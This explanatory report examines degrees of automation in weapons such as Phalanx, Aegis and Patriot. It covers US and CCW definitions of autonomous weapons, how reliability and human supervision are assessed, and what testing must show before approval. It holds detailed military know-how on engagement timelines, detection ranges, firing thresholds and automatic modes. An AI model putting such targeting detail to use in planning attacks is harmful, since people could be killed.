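# Degrees of automation in lethal weapons and the evidence for their reliability

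## Degrees of automation and the meaning of reliability

In an automated weapon, sensors and software carry out some or all of the steps between detecting an object and firing at it. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles, shells and aircraft that arrive too fast for a crew to handle by hand. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers 20 kilometres in just over a minute. In that time, the crew or the weapon must detect, identify and hit it. The best-known examples are Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends a ship at close range; Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers; and Patriot, a land-based air defence missile system. Each can find, choose and fire on targets while a crew watches and can stop it.

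Newer weapons, including drones that search for targets over land, perform more of the same steps in less orderly surroundings. How much we can learn about them from the long experience with ship and air defences depends on what a given weapon does by itself and on what people mean by "reliable". Both are less settled than people suggest when they confidently call a weapon "autonomous" or "reliable".

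### From detection to firing

An engagement usually has six steps. A radar or camera detects an object, and software tracks its movement. The crew or the software then identifies the object as friendly, hostile, civilian or unknown. The fourth step is deciding whether to fire, the fifth is firing, and the sixth is assessing whether the target is destroyed or needs another shot.

A track is the system's running record of one detected object, with its position, speed and assigned identity. A rotating radar receives separate echoes from an aircraft rather than a continuous signal, so software has to match new echoes with old ones. If it matches them incorrectly, one aircraft can appear as two, or two aircraft can swap tracks, which leaves a previously correct identity attached to the wrong aircraft. Crews mostly work from tracks rather than raw echoes, so these errors can affect their decisions.

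The classic aid to identification is IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy. A friendly aircraft may have the wrong code or a broken transponder (the radio that replies), and a civilian aircraft doesn't have the military code at all. IFF can therefore identify only friends, and the crew or the software has to sort the rest by speed, height, course and any other available information.

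Designers can automate each step separately. A homing missile steers itself to its target after launch, but a pilot may have picked that target by eye. In another weapon, software may detect, track and rank objects in the sky, but fire only after a person presses a button. The degree of automation is how much of the sequence the weapon performs without human action, and a single label for it doesn't show which steps are automated.

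### The American categories

Much of the public debate borrows its labels from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, after someone has activated it, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Operator-supervised weapons are a subset of the autonomous ones. They too select and engage by themselves, but their design gives operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon malfunctions. (The category also affects how much senior approval a weapon needs.)

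Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen and time the shot. The category also includes missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, if the crew's procedures maximize the chance that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. With these missiles, the human selection is only as reliable as the crew's prediction of what the seeker will find.

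A "specific target group" is also narrower than a type of target. The directive's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks, and its glossary expressly excludes a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the online law and security journal Just Security, tests this boundary with a hypothetical case. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive the tanks have scattered to seek cover. If the drones then hunt the tanks one by one and attack any tank of the right model, they fall outside the semi-autonomous category under the glossary's definition. The glossary does not settle whether the scattered tanks still make up the group that the operator selected.

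Outside the Pentagon, people more often talk about loops. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, equates "human in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, "human on the loop" with supervised ones, and "human out of the loop" with full autonomy. These phrases are serviceable but unofficial. While the 2012 version of the directive was in force, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, published *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which pointed out that, contrary to common belief, the department's policy never used the phrase "human in the loop" and did not ban autonomous weapons. The 2023 glossary also omits the phrase, and there is still no ban.

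A weapon can move between categories without any change to its hardware. Altius, a family of drones from the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks in groups. Anduril has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop", which would make it an operator-supervised weapon. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive described an operator who must make the final call each time the drone finds a potential target. Used that way, it is semi-autonomous. Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, makes the same point about counter-rocket guns, an older kind of weapon that shoots down incoming rockets, shells and mortar rounds. He writes in the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* that such a gun can fall into any of the three categories, depending on how its crew uses it.

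If a drone flies a thousand missions without incident while an operator approves every shot, the record is evidence of how reliable the drone and operator are together. The operator may have rejected many bad proposals, and unless someone logged them, it is impossible to tell from the record how the drone would have performed alone.

### The dispute over the definition

The Congressional Research Service notes that there is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Much of the disagreement is about whether to classify a weapon by what it can do or by what its users let it do. The American definitions use both criteria. They describe an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended" to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone like Altius arguably meets both definitions when an operator approves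 each attack.

Governments have argued over the same problem for years in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts certain weapons. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the group's draft of December 2025, covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. An earlier draft had only "select and engage", and *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, lists "identify" among the most debated issues of the September 2025 session. When the chair restored the word, some delegations worried that it would narrow the definition, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. Each added verb is one more thing a machine must do unaided before the definition applies, and a manufacturer could claim that a weapon does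 not "identify" anything if its operator typed in a description of the target. The draft addresses this with a clause that still counts a weapon when a human sets the target's parameters.

The 128 member states agreed on basic elements of a definition on the night of 4 September 2026, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced. Shortly before the adoption, the chair read out the group's understanding of the text, which is recorded in a United Nations transcript. According to this statement, the words "is capable of" determine whether a weapon meets the definition, regardless of its purpose or primary function. The group had considered proposals to include those criteria but did not adopt them. On this reading, a drone able to choose its own targets would seem to meet the definition even if its users always made the final decision. The chair also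 distinguished between groups of targets in a way close to the American position. A formation that the attackers themselves have selected is a specific group, but a category within which the machine selects targets is not.

Others object to the scale itself. Cox, writing for the Lieber Institute, argues that it measures only human involvement, and would also classify weapons by their purpose, by what automation contributes to their functions and by how engineers programmed them. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the definition should include the software that selects targets and assigns drones to them, since the lethal decision is increasingly made there rather than in the drone. Their argument is strong where reliability is concerned, because an error in shared targeting software can affect every weapon the software controls, and a test of one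 munition would not reveal it.

The American directive may change. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, but the government had published no new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a dispatch from the Chinese news agency Xinhua. This report therefore uses the 2023 definitions.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)'s *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft definition of autonomous weapons "workable and principled". It also urged states to keep a requirement that the weapons identify, select and engage targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats then had "predictable" and "reliable"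 removed from the text on the last day of the Geneva talks. What such a requirement would demand of a weapon depends on which of two different properties is meant.

### Equipment reliability and decision reliability

Engineers normally use "reliability" to mean equipment reliability, the probability that hardware and software run without breakdown for a stated time under stated conditions. If breakdowns come at a constant average rate, with a mean of M hours between them, the probability of running for t hours without one is e^(−t/M). A radar with a mean of 200 hours between breakdowns has an 89 per cent chance of lasting a 24-hour watch. Equipment reliability is fairly easy to measure because breakdowns are obvious and every hour of running adds data.

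Decision reliability is the probability that the weapon and its crew together make the right choice, to fire or to hold fire, under stated conditions. A gun can run for a year without a fault and then fire at a friendly helicopter while every component works to specification. Decision reliability is measured per decision, so hours of uneventful running add almost no evidence. The stated conditions also matter far more. They cover the whole operating environment, meaning everything outside the weapon that affects its performance: targets, bystanders, clutter, weather, jamming, the tempo of events and the workload of the crew.

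The crew's contribution to a supervised weapon's reliability is easy to overrate. If the software picks a wrong target once in 1,000 decisions and the crew stops nine in ten of those mistakes, wrong shots occur once in 10,000 decisions. But the crew has to achieve that rate in cases where the software has already erred, and in those cases the crew is often looking at the same faulty track. Crews are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other information. If they catch only one mistake in ten, wrong shots occur nine times in 10,000 decisions, compared with ten without supervision.

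The Department of Defense uses a broad notion of failure that covers both properties. The causes it lists include malfunctions, coding errors, human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

### Two errors and one threshold

A wrong decision can result in an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against something the operators did not mean to attack, such as a friendly or civilian aircraft. The Department of Defense also counts unacceptable collateral damage as an unintended engagement. A wrong decision can also result in a missed engagement, which is a failure to fire at, or to stop, a real threat.

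For a given weapon and situation, reducing one of the two errors increases the other. Software might give every track a score for how threatening it looks and fire when the score passes a threshold. The scores of harmless objects and real threats overlap, since an airliner and an attacking aircraft may fly at similar speeds and heights. In an invented example, the scores of harmless tracks follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of threats a bell curve centred on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The weapon meets 1,000 harmless tracks and 10 threats.

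| Firing threshold | Harmless tracks fired on (of 1,000) | Threats missed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67 | 0.7 |
| 2.5 | 6 | 3.1 |
| 3.5 | 0.2 | 6.9 |

The best row depends on how bad a miss is compared with a wrong shot. If p is the probability that a track is a threat, firing makes sense when p times the harm from a miss exceeds (1 − p) times the harm from a wrong shot. Someone who considers a wrong shot nine times as bad as a miss should fire only when p is above 90 per cent. A captain who expects a single missed missile to sink the ship will accept much less certainty. Requiring a crew to wait for visual confirmation has a similar effect to raising the threshold, even if the software is unchanged.

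The amount of air traffic matters as much as the threshold. In airspace closed to civilians, with only 10 harmless tracks, the same software at the lowest threshold in the table would produce 0.7 wrong shots instead of 67. A low rate of wrong shots therefore means little without the rate of missed threats and a description of the surroundings. Any weapon can avoid unintended engagements by never firing, but the Department of Defense interprets its policy as reducing them to acceptable levels while still accomplishing the mission. Reducing both errors at once requires better information, such as from a sharper sensor, an IFF reply or a few more seconds of observation, though there may not be time for more observation against a fast missile.

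### What different kinds of evidence can observe

The directive requires two kinds of testing for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Developmental testing looks for faults during design and checks that the weapon meets its specifications. Engineers can repeat a trial many times, change one condition at a time and record everything. Operational testing checks whether the weapon works when ordinary crews use it under realistic conditions. Testers can therefore observe the decisions of weapon and crew together, but on a range they choose the targets, and the crew knows that no airliner is at risk. Simulation allows far more runs, including ones too dangerous or expensive to stage, but the results depend on how well the model matches the real sensors, crews and enemies.

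Testers can use statistical theory to work out how strong a claim a given number of trials can support, provided the trials resemble the use the claim is about, but the theory provides no observations of weapons. Experiments on operators isolate the human part. Researchers can give people deliberately wrong advice from a machine and count how often they accept it, which nobody would do with live missiles.

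Combat records are the only evidence of how a weapon performs against real enemies who are trying to defeat it, but they are incomplete. A missile that gets through usually leaves a crater, but the true identity of something destroyed in the air can remain uncertain, and hardly anyone records the harmless aircraft at which a battery rightly held fire. Without a count of those aircraft, analysts cannot calculate the rate of unintended engagements. Accident investigators can use recorded data, wreckage and interviews to follow a bad decision through each step from detection to firing and find where it went wrong. However, they begin only after a failure, so they cannot determine how many similar situations ended well.

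## How Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot decide to fire

Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot fire by themselves only "under defined conditions", according to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on AI in weapons. Engineers built most of these conditions into the Phalanx gun, while an Aegis crew writes many of its own before and during a deployment. Patriot's automatic mode runs on logic that, by one insider's account, engineers first wrote for a different weapon.

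### How many seconds a crew has

Anti-ship missiles often fly only a few metres above the water, where the curve of the earth hides them from a ship's radar until they are close. A radar h metres above the sea can detect an object g metres above the sea from up to about 4.1 × (√h + √g) kilometres away. With the radar at 15 metres and the missile at 5 metres, that is 25 kilometres. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, part of an undated US Navy training manual, distinguishes subsonic missiles, which fly at about 0.9 times the speed of sound (roughly 300 metres per second), from supersonic ones, which fly at at least twice the speed of sound (roughly 700 metres per second).

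Suppose a captain wants to destroy the faster kind of missile 9 kilometres from the ship, using an interceptor that averages 900 metres per second. The interceptor needs 10 seconds to get there. The attacking missile covers 7 kilometres in that time, so the ship has to launch while the attacking missile is still 16 kilometres away, which is 13 seconds after the radar first detects it. If the software takes 4 seconds to establish a track and the launcher takes 3 seconds to prepare and fire, the crew has 6 seconds left to identify the object and decide.

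| Step | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 700 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Establishing a track | 4 s | 4 s |
| Identifying and deciding | 36 s | 6 s |
| Preparing and launching | 3 s | 3 s |
| Interceptor's flight | 10 s | 10 s |
| Time left if the interceptor misses | 30 s | 13 s |
| Total from detection to impact | 83 s | 36 s |

The processing times and the 9 kilometres are assumptions, but the total is consistent with the training manual, which allows less than a minute between detecting such a missile and engaging it. Any second attempt also has to fit into the last 13 seconds. If the crew takes 2 seconds to see that the first interceptor has missed and fires again at once, the second interceptor launches when the incoming missile is 5.5 kilometres away. If the crew takes another 6 seconds to decide, the missile is little more than a kilometre away at launch.

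A high-flying missile gives more warning. In *Battle Group Operations*, a 1981 article on naval air defence, Phillips describes a missile at three times the speed of sound that a group of ships detects at 100 nautical miles (185 kilometres). The group has about three minutes before it arrives to track it, identify it, judge the threat, choose which ship will respond, pass on the order, compute a trajectory, launch and guide an interceptor, check the result and perhaps launch again. That may be enough time for one missile, but Phillips expected that a group might have to run several dozen such engagements at once. With 24 missiles in the air, an officer who had to approve each shot would have seven and a half seconds per missile, even if the other steps took no time.

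The case for automatic firing is therefore strong for fast, low missiles and for mass attacks, but much weaker for a single subsonic missile, which leaves the crew about half a minute. Automating the other steps always helps, because each second saved on tracking or calculation leaves one more second for the decision.

### Phalanx

Phalanx is a ship's last defence against missiles. It is a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun with two radars in a dome above it. According to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), it can on its own search for, evaluate, track and fire at targets, and assess the result. Kunstmann's Navy article *Close-in Weapons Systems* (2025) describes it as a stand-alone defence that engineers have since worked to integrate with Aegis.

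Phalanx's search radar scans the air around the ship. When it detects something approaching at a speed typical of a missile, it passes the track to a second radar, which measures the object's speed, height and bearing more precisely. This description comes from Military Machine, a popular website; the Navy's own texts give less detail about how the gun recognises a threat. But it is consistent with other sources. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) found that air defence systems mostly identify threats by trajectory and velocity. Naval Gazing, a naval history blog, reports that the radar in the first version of Phalanx could mistake the movement of a helicopter's blades for the movement of the helicopter itself, and so compute that it was approaching much faster than it was. Phalanx doesn't use IFF, so its software may be unable to distinguish a friendly aircraft on the wrong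 course at the wrong speed from a missile.

Published ranges for Phalanx differ. Naval Gazing puts detection at about 5.5 kilometres, the handover to the tracking radar at 4.2 kilometres and the first shots at 1.8 kilometres. That leaves 12 seconds between detection and firing for a missile travelling at 300 metres per second, and 5 seconds for one at 700 metres per second. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, a technical reference page, says a version from the late 1980s ranks the first six threats it detects at about 9.1 kilometres and engages at 3.6 kilometres. The same page gives a maximum effective range of about 1.5 kilometres, so the 3.6-kilometre figure may mark where the engagement starts rather than where hits become likely.

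Once the gun is firing, the tracking radar follows both the target and the outgoing rounds. The computer calculates how far the rounds are missing by and adjusts the aim to bring that distance to zero. For example, if they pass 2 metres to the left of a missile 1,000 metres away, the gun turns about a tenth of a degree to the right. Engineers call this closed-loop spotting, and Naval Gazing cites an estimate that it makes the gun about ten times as lethal. It corrects aiming errors, such as those caused by wind or a slightly misaligned barrel, but not the choice of target, so it also makes the gun more lethal to a friendly aircraft mistaken for a missile.

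The gun has little time for these corrections. According to the same blog, the original specification required Phalanx to stop missiles at least 210 metres from the ship, because burning debris keeps flying forward. Between 1.8 kilometres and that limit, a gun firing 50 rounds a second can fire about 270 rounds at the slower missile and 115 at the faster one. The first version carried just under 1,000 rounds, enough for perhaps five targets. According to NavWeaps, two men needed 10 to 30 minutes to change the magazine. Firing needlessly could therefore leave the ship without its gun when a real missile arrived. Later versions hold 1,550 rounds and take under five minutes to reload.

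The crew controls Phalanx from a local panel or from a remote one in the combat information centre, the room where officers follow the battle on screens. In automatic mode, the computer program picks the target, fires and assesses whether the target is destroyed, but the operator can break off the engagement with a manual override. *Close-In Weapon System Radar* explains that in manual mode Phalanx still finds and evaluates the target by itself, then displays "recommend fire", and the operator fires the gun. The name "manual" is therefore slightly misleading, since the American directive would call Phalanx in this mode a semi-autonomous weapon. The crew can also leave the gun on standby, which prevents it from firing.

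A single Phalanx mount can work in two ways at the same time. In the current version, an operator can use an infrared camera to aim at small boats and fire in short bursts while the search radar keeps looking for missiles, which the mount can engage automatically, according to Naval Gazing. Practice also differs between navies. A British minister told Parliament in 2014, in an answer that Bode and Watts quote, that a human had to authorise weapons release in British operations, even with Phalanx.

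### Aegis

Aegis connects a ship's radar, computers, displays and missile launchers into one combat system. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan says in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* that the Navy wanted it to defend carrier groups against large Soviet raids, in which many anti-ship missiles would arrive almost at once. Its radar can search for targets, track them and guide missiles at the same time, and can follow more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021).

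In Aegis, the Command and Decision component merges data from the ship's sensors into tracks and helps to evaluate them. The Weapons Control System calculates when to fire and where the interceptor should meet the target. Between these two steps, operators select the weapon, according to *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), a Navy article about the system. Aegis can also select the weapon itself if the crew has given it instructions in advance.

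The crew does so with doctrine statements, which are if-then rules typed in at a console. *Fire Control Systems*, another part of the Navy's training material, says they "define automatic actions for targets meeting specific conditions." *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a naval officer at the US Naval War College, lists what the conditions can refer to, including a track's position, altitude, course and speed, the point where its course will bring it closest to the ship, its assigned identity, its IFF reply, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or under water.

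Real doctrine statements are not public, but three invented ones show how they could work:

| Statement | If the track is | Then |
|---|---|---|
| A | airborne, closing, faster than 250 m/s, below 100 m, within 40 km and without a friendly IFF reply | prepare a missile and wait for the operator's consent |
| B | the same, but within 15 km | launch without waiting |
| C | giving a friendly IFF reply | do not engage |

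An airliner flying at 230 metres per second and a height of 10,000 metres meets none of these conditions. A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres per second meets statement A when it comes over the horizon at 25 kilometres. The operator then has 33 seconds to consent before it crosses the 15-kilometre line and statement B takes over. In both cases the rules do what the crew wants. They fail with a friendly jet returning low and fast with a broken transponder, which also meets A and then B, and with a hostile attack drone flying at 50 metres per second, which never meets either.

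Montgomery explains that before a deployment, the crew obtains the characteristics of the threats it is likely to face and writes both general and threat-specific statements. The crew also uses these statements to set which sectors the radar concentrates on. It should revise them when the ship moves to a region with different threats.

The degree of human consent required to fire can also be set. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat system manuals, distinguishes manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation for ships in general. These correspond roughly to three arrangements on an Aegis ship. In the first, operators pick the target and order the engagement, using tracks and firing calculations from the computer. In the second, the system chooses a target and prepares the shot, but operators control the launch. In the third, a track that meets a doctrine statement can trigger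 a launch, while operators watch and intervene if necessary.

Montgomery reports that, in practice, the US Navy deliberately includes a human step before launch. Crews write this step into the doctrine statements and also have a physical safeguard, the Fire Inhibit Switch, which uses a key to enable or disable the ship's vertical missile launchers. The human step makes an operator-supervised weapon semi-autonomous. The commanding officer may delegate some tasks, but officers generally understand the decision to use lethal force as the commander's own.

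Montgomery interviewed combat system operators and found that they didn't trust Aegis enough to let it fire by itself, partly because they didn't fully understand how doctrine statements interact. If a crew added a statement D to the invented rules, telling the system to ignore everything inside a civilian air corridor, the crew would also need to know whether B or D prevails when a missile flies through the corridor. The operators also distrusted the radar, which can show objects that don't exist, or miss ones that do, near a coast or in turbulent air. The error rate is classified. Montgomery nonetheless argues that relying on a human to catch the system's mistakes is becoming more dangerous as missiles get faster. The table of seconds above supports the point about time, but it isn't evidence that the software would identify targets correctly without a human.

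*Fire Control Systems* calls Aegis the most reliable system in the fleet because built-in tests continuously check for equipment failures and switch to backups when one occurs. This claim about equipment reliability does not cover badly written doctrine statements.

### Patriot

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station for the crew. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of student slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes two main crew roles. The tactical control officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage. An assistant helps identify them and fires the missile.

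Before a Patriot battery fires, its software classifies the track, largely by its flight profile. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early, coasts, and comes down steeply at several times the speed of sound. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, heads straight for the battery's radar. Most aircraft fly slower and more level than either, and they turn. These differences usually hold, but an aircraft descending towards the battery can resemble an anti-radiation missile, and radar interference can create a track where there is no object. Both kinds of mistake preceded shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003.

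Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode. Crews can also put their launchers on standby, but if the battery is in automatic mode, ordering a launcher back to ready status may cause it to fire immediately.

Much of what is publicly known about the automatic mode comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes semi-automatic mode as a modest step beyond Hawk, the air defence missile that preceded Patriot. He found automatic mode so different that he once asked an engineer at one of the main contractors where its logic had come from. The engineer said they had adapted it from Safeguard, the first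 operational American defence against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s.

This is one man's recollection of one conversation, and he cites no design document. But he was closely involved in the studies that accompanied Patriot's development, and the story would explain why Patriot's automatic mode, as he describes it from his own experience, is all or nothing. Safeguard was similar in that its crew gave permission to start and the computer then fought most of the battle. Patriot's automatic mode has few of what Hawley calls "decision leverage points", places where an operator could influence the engagement logic while it runs. Aegis crews can write different rules for different kinds of track, whereas a Patriot crew in automatic mode mostly has to accept the logic as it is or stop the shot.

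When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. Hawley's early studies had supported that guidance, at least for defence against aircraft. Upgrades that began in 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scuds. Hawley considers that choice unavoidable, because engaging ballistic missiles is too complex and too fast for an operator to take part in directly. But he objects that the Army then took the experience as a reason to rely on automatic mode in general.

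Bertuccelli's slides allow a rough check of the claim about time. They give the crew 10 to 60 seconds to verify a launch, predict the impact point and identify the target, then 20 seconds to choose a launcher and load data into the interceptor. If the battery's radar first detects a missile 100 kilometres away, closing at 1,500 metres per second, the missile will hit in 67 seconds. A crew that launches after 30 seconds leaves 37 for the interceptor's flight, but one that needs 80 seconds is too late. Some of the Iraqi missiles took 6 or 7 minutes from launch to impact, so early warning from other sensors could help, but only if it reached the battery. On these figures, a crew could conceivably consent to each shot, but with almost no time to spare.

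### The assumptions in each design

All three weapons use some combination of a target's speed, height, course and position as a proxy for hostility. How well this works depends on what else is in the sky.

Phalanx treats anything approaching the ship at missile-like speed within a few kilometres as an attack. This is usually reasonable on the open sea in wartime, since few friendly pilots would fly that way towards a warship. Because the gun lacks IFF, the crew must keep friendly aircraft away or take it out of automatic mode when they come near. The naval version is also safe to fire only when nothing of value lies behind the target, as it fires solid metal darts that drop into the sea if they miss. The US Army could not rely on this when it wanted Phalanx to protect its bases in Iraq from rockets and mortar rounds. The land version therefore fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves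 in the air before they can fall on houses, as Naval Gazing explains. The new ammunition dealt with stray rounds but did not help the gun tell friendly aircraft from threats.

Aegis has fewer fixed assumptions about targets because the crew supplies them. It depends on the crew knowing what threats to expect, writing correct rules for them and updating those rules for the ship's present location. It also depends on accurate tracks, which are harder to ensure close to land than on the open ocean.

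Patriot's automatic mode suits a sky in which nearly everything that looks like a missile is one. The mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to fight the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers had good reasons to set a very low firing threshold, because there are no airliners at that altitude and a miss would mean a nuclear explosion. Patriot works in the lower atmosphere among friendly, civilian and hostile aircraft, and Hawley calls the logic "brittle" there, meaning that it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The mode was included partly because it was already available and partly because it promised to be useful in some Cold War scenarios, including nuclear attack, in which commanders would accept far more risk than usual.

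All three designs also depend on someone noticing when the other assumptions no longer hold. People are more likely to notice when they have hours rather than seconds. A captain can see that a ship has entered busy airspace and order the crew to require consent for every launch, but an operator with 6 seconds to act is unlikely to work out that a doctrine statement no longer suits the region. For the fastest threats, the crew therefore makes its main decision, which mode and rules to use, before any particular target appears.

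### How common such automation is

Bode and Watts, two researchers in international relations, catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are close-in weapons like Phalanx, eleven defend a wider area, as Patriot does, and six, including the version of Aegis for missile defence, intercept ballistic missiles. The 28 systems come from China, India, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United States and several European countries.

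Air defence systems generally offer a manual mode, in which the operator authorises each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system can fire within programmed limits. Such automation is decades old. The Soviet AK-630M and the French Crotale entered service in the late 1970s, at about the same time as Phalanx, and modernised versions of all three remain in use. Bode and Watts found reported response times of around 6 seconds from detection to engagement in automatic mode for five of the close-in weapons, including Crotale, the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1. The long-range Russian S-400 reportedly takes 9 to 10 seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. People involved in designing an Indian missile defence system said it might need human intervention only to abort an interception.

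The catalogue is better evidence that such modes exist than of how well they perform or how often crews use them. Its sources include manufacturers' advertising, and Bode and Watts call the entries "indicative". They chose weapons from the leading developers of military autonomy and ones involved in airliner disasters, and left out some for which too little information was public, so the catalogue can't show what share of all air defences can fire automatically. Rules of engagement are mostly secret and change with the situation, so a weapon may have an automatic mode that its owners rarely switch on.

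Bode and Watts conclude that human control over some of these weapons' targeting decisions has become meaningless, because nobody can deliberate about a target in 6 seconds. But in 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, found that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful human control, because they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, attack munitions rather than people, and allow a human to override them. Bode and Watts have the better argument about the override, at least when the target is a fast missile. The Campaign's other reasons are sound as long as the assumptions about targets and surroundings hold, but they apply less well to Patriot, which also engages crewed aircraft.

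## What must be shown before a weapon is approved

A new American weapon goes through several approvals, in which different officials look at different evidence, rather than receiving a single certificate of reliability. Directive 3000.09, which defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons for the United States, also links these approvals.

| Approval | Main evidence | Needed for supervised ship and base defences? |
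|---|---|---|
| Safety review | Known hazards, and the steps that reduce them | Yes |
| Developmental and operational testing | Trials of the weapon, later with ordinary crews | Yes |
| Legal review | The weapon's design, intended use and test results | Yes |
| Senior review | All of the above, plus plans for training and monitoring | No |

### Safety review

The safety review begins with a list of things that could go wrong, such as a missile launching while a sailor is servicing it. The directive refers designers to Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's general method for system safety. Engineers rate each hazard's severity and probability, which together determine its level of risk. On the standard's example scale, a hazard is a "serious" risk if it could kill someone and has between a one-in-a-million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring during an item's life. The engineers try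 to design the hazard out, and an official then has to accept whatever risk remains, with higher risks requiring a more senior official.

Measured failure rates work well for assessing a relay or a fuse. Software doesn't wear out, and a badly written rule fails every time the wrong conditions occur. The standard therefore grades software by how much control it has over a hazard and how bad the result could be. Software that can cause harm before anyone can intervene needs the most thorough analysis and testing. The resulting file shows how carefully the engineers worked, but not a measured rate of wrong decisions.

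### What testing has to show

Under the Department of Defense's directive, testing and training must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected in realistic surroundings, against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. It must be robust enough to make failures unlikely and limit their consequences.

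These requirements interact. Suppose a drone is programmed to search one valley for 20 minutes. If jamming blocks satellite navigation and the drone misjudges its speed by 1 metre per second, it will be 1.2 kilometres off course by the end. It may then be over a village outside the valley while its software still places it inside. Testing the area limit only with good satellite reception would not reveal this problem, so testers need to test the limit under jamming too.

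The 2012 version of the directive set a higher standard, at least on paper. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the group that drafted it, observed that the 2023 version replaced "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence". The newer wording is more realistic, because no number of successful trials can rule out a failure in the next one. But confidence is a testable standard only if it has a number attached, such as 95 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of decisions are right. The directive gives no such number. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and it calls for stricter proof where an unintended engagement would do more harm. A weapon for use near civilians should therefore face a harder test than one for the open sea, but the directive does not specify how much harder.

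The rules for operator controls are more concrete. A trained operator must be able to readily understand the displays, tell which actions are the operator's and which are the weapon's, check the weapon's status, and switch functions on and off by a clear procedure. Engineers can inspect a switch in a laboratory, but checking whether a tired crew under attack knows which mode the weapon is in requires operational testing.

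### Testing again after changes

After approval, the directive requires further tests when the software changes, and monitoring to detect changes in the operating environment that call for more tests. In the directive's terms, a weapon's possible conditions are its "operating states", and the possible moves between them form a "state transition matrix". The moves matter because a weapon that is safe in one state can become dangerous on leaving it, like a Patriot launcher coming off standby in automatic mode. A weapon with four states has up to 12 such moves, and a fifth state can add as many as eight more. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation can order tests of each new state, and changes to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

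This approach suits Patriot better than it suits a drone whose software has learned to recognise targets from example images. Retraining on new images can change what the drone fires at without adding any state. The directive requires tests after such a change, but their stated purpose is to check that "critical safety features have not been degraded". It's unclear whether the ability to tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle counts as one, though it should for a drone over farmland.

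Testers must also confirm that the military can rapidly reprogram AI weapons with new data, which allows engineers to correct bad behaviour soon after someone discovers it. But every correction needs testing, so rapid reprogramming is safe only if retesting is nearly as rapid.

### Legal review

The directive requires military departments to have lawyers review every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they intend to buy or modify. The lawyers examine whether the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, especially the law of war. Among other things, they consider whether a user can direct it at a particular military target, since a weapon that strikes soldiers and civilians without distinction is unlawful by its nature.

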